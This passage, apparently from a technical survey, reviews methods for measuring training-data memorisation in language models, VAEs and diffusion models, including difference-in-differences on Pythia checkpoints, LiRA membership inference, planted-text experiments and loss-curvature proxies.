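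Suppose the average log-probability of a batch is −5,000 just before the model trains on it and −4,900 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for the held-out texts rises from −5,100 to −5,040 because the model is improving in general. The estimate is the batch's gain minus the held-out texts' gain, or 100 − 60 = 40. Subtracting the two averages at the later checkpoint would give 140, but 100 of that difference existed before the model trained on the batch, because the batch was easier than the held-out texts.

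The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that the batch's average would have changed by the same amount as the held-out average if the model had not trained on the batch. This is weaker than assuming the two groups are equally easy, but it can fail. For example, if later batches contain many near-duplicates of the batch's texts but few of the held-out ones, the model would have improved faster on the batch's texts anyway. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

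Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia, a family of eight public language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They sampled 100 texts from every 1,000 training steps, plus 2,000 held-out texts, and measured each text's log-probability at 96 checkpoints. This takes about 1.6 million evaluations per model and no training.

Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting effect. On average, the effect of training on a text faded, then levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. The immediate effect rose and fell with the learning rate, but texts from the end of training had the largest remaining effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that later updates are too small to overwrite what the model learned from these texts. An earlier study of Pythia had found that a text's position in training made no difference. Lesci and colleagues attribute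 the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods.

The pattern of memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well. This could let developers plan the order of the data for an expensive run by testing a small model first.

The estimator describes one particular trained model, rather than averaging over many runs as the subset estimator does, but it gives only the average effect for a group of texts. An average of 40 could mean that every text gained 40, or that a tenth of them gained 400 and the others nothing, so the estimator can't replace a memorisation score for each example.

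### Thousands of reference models and planted text

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did train in-models and out-models from scratch. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million web texts each. In most experiments they used 128 models per setting, because doubling that number improved the results by only 0.2%.

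They applied the membership test LiRA to the loss on each text. They report the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen other text, where 0.5 is chance. When models saw their data once and the amount of data grew in proportion to model size, this probability ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend by size. Repetition made training texts easier to detect, and for a model with 140 million weights the probability rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

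When a model sees a text only once, the effect of that text is usually small compared with the variation between training runs. LiRA's results for individual texts were also unstable, with the probability of correctly identifying a given training text having an average standard deviation of 0.14 across repetitions with different seeds and audited models.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied larger models by adding text to the training data instead of leaving text out. For each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion weights) and amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), they trained one model on ordinary data and another on the same data with added book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used fewer of these levels. They also deleted existing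 documents that matched these texts, so the counts were accurate.

Because the assignment was random, comparing texts with one copy to texts with none in the same model gives an estimate of the average effect of adding a text once. An estimate for one particular text is weaker because the ordinary model lacks all the added texts, not just that one, and each combination of size and data has only one pair of models.

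The risk of memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set. A password that appeared once was easier to recover from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Wei and colleagues also trained six models with the added text at different stages, and found that models can forget text that appears only early in training. This agrees with the Pythia results, and both groups recommend that developers who have to use sensitive text put it early in training. The larger Hubble dataset is only a thirtieth the size of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, a commercial model that Meta released in 2024.

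### Removal effects and verbatim reproduction

Much research on language models instead treats a text as memorised if it is extractable, meaning that the model, given the text's opening, continues with the exact words that follow. Lesci and colleagues point out that this measures the effect of removing the text from training only if the model could not have produced the continuation without training on that text. This assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but not for a short or predictable one.

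Suppose a standard software licence appears on 10,000 web pages in a model's training data. The licence is probably extractable, meaning the model can reproduce it word for word, but removing any one copy from the training data would have almost no effect.

The question-and-answer experiment shows the same split. Meeus and colleagues gave each model a question and measured the word overlap between its answer and the recorded one on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.36 for records with near-duplicates and 0.07 for unique records, even though the unique records had almost three times the self-influence.

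Even removing every exact copy of a sequence from the training data may not stop a model from completing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. They deleted all exact copies of these sequences and retrained from scratch, but the new models still completed up to 40% of them. Also deleting passages that shared any five consecutive tokens with a sequence reduced this to about 1%. The sequences the models could still complete were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test with 1,000 sequences on a model with about a billion weights, and a significant fraction were still extractable.

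Liu and colleagues made a model reproduce a text that was never in its training data. They fine-tuned it on many versions of the text, each with about half of the tokens replaced at random. A model with only 500 million weights learned to complete the original exactly.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for the two goals this creates. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, while "unlearning" removes everything the model learned from examples of that kind. Stopping a model from reciting the licence requires unlearning, because the model would still recite it after perfect untraining of one page.

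The opposite case is a text that affects the model but never appears in its output. Suppose that training on a 50-token passage raises the average probability of each correct token from 0.3 to 0.4. The log-probability of the passage then rises by 14.4, which may be easy to detect. But the chance of generating all 50 tokens in a row is still about 1 in $10^{20}$.

Hayes and colleagues took the 713 training texts among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even the easiest text would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating the continuation at least once.

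### The two low-compute scores on language models

None of these studies calculates ensemble agreement or holdout retraining for a language model. Both would be easy to define by averaging the divergence between two sets of output probabilities over the tokens in a text. Holdout retraining looks especially practical because it needs only one trained model and some further training.

The nearest equivalent to ensemble agreement is a check by Liu and colleagues, who tested whether GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, completed the deleted sequences in the same way as their retrained model. They took a matching completion as a sign that the sequence followed a general pattern. Ensemble agreement relies on similar reasoning, that models agree on examples for which they have plenty of other evidence. The check also has a similar weakness, since two models can agree on a famous quotation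 because both were trained on it.

Like holdout retraining, difference-in-differences tracks a model's output on old examples while the model trains on new ones. But it starts from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the old examples, and it subtracts the change on texts the model never trained on. Holdout retraining makes neither comparison, so it also counts changes unrelated to having trained on the example. Public checkpoints such as Pythia's would allow a direct comparison of the two methods on groups of texts.

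### Leaving images out of a generator's training set

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, defined a memorisation score for image generators that assign a probability to each image. The score is the log of the average probability that models give the image when they train with it, minus the same quantity for models that train without it.

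They estimate it by cross-validation:

1. Split the training set at random into ten equal parts.
2. Train ten models, leaving out a different part each time.
3. Repeat both steps ten times with new splits, which gives 100 models.
4. For each image, compare its average probability under the 90 in-models and the 10 out-models.

$$M_i = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{90}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{in}} p_k(x_i)\Big) - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{out}} p_k(x_i)\Big).$$

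This is the subset estimator with 90% subsets, except that every image gets exactly ten out-models instead of a number that varies by chance.

Taking the average before the logarithm biases the score upward. Log-probabilities of whole images can differ by dozens between runs, so the run with the highest probability can determine almost the entire average. The score then compares the best of 90 models with the best of 10, and the best of 90 will usually be higher even if the image had no effect. For example, if log-probabilities vary between runs with a standard deviation of 50, an image whose removal had no effect would get a score of about 44 on average. Averaging the log-probabilities themselves would avoid this bias.

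The experiments used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and learn to rebuild it. On CIFAR-10 the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. A score of 97 means that the image is $e^{97}$ times as probable under models trained with it as under models trained without it. This factor is so large because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the increase per number is only about 3%.

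On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, over half of the images with the top 5% of memorisation scores had typical log-probabilities when they were in the training set. On MNIST, including one image of a digit in the training set raised its log-probability from −178 to −97, which was about average for that digit. A low probability therefore isn't a reliable sign of memorisation. A gap between training and test loss isn't reliable either, since van den Burg and Williams found memorisation scores of up to 80 in a setting with no visible gap.

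They also used a common test for copying, which checks whether generated images are closer to a training image than held-out images are. The result did not correlate strongly with the memorisation score. As with text, how much a model depends on an example is a separate question from how often it produces something similar.

### Loss curvature in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* tested whether the pixel-based curvature score for classifiers also works for diffusion models. It trained models on 128 to 4,096 small ImageNet pictures, and on 128 or 10,240 CelebA photographs. It generated 10,000 images from each model and counted an image as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to any other.

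Average curvature over the training images rose along with the share of copies, though it started rising before copying began. On CelebA, the point where curvature on held-out images diverged from curvature on training images was a better sign that copying was starting. On ImageNet, the difference between the two peaked when many models were already copying heavily, too late for a warning. The loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so it could not serve as a warning.

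Curvature was much less useful for individual images. When copying began, copied images had higher curvature than the rest, but once copying was widespread, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

The paper also compares curvature with the effect of removing images from the training data. The ten most memorised images were removed from training sets of 128 and 1,024 images, the model was retrained without them, and the difference in loss on each image was tracked during training. Curvature roughly followed the changes in this difference until late in training, when the two diverged. This evidence is limited because it covers only ten images per training set and all ten were removed at once, which was 8% of the data in the smaller set.

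The paper also links the two quantities mathematically. Under several assumptions, the change in loss from removing an image has an upper limit that increases with curvature and with the distance to the nearest other training image. But the formula uses the curvature of the model trained without the image, so calculating it exactly requires the retraining that a proxy is supposed to avoid.
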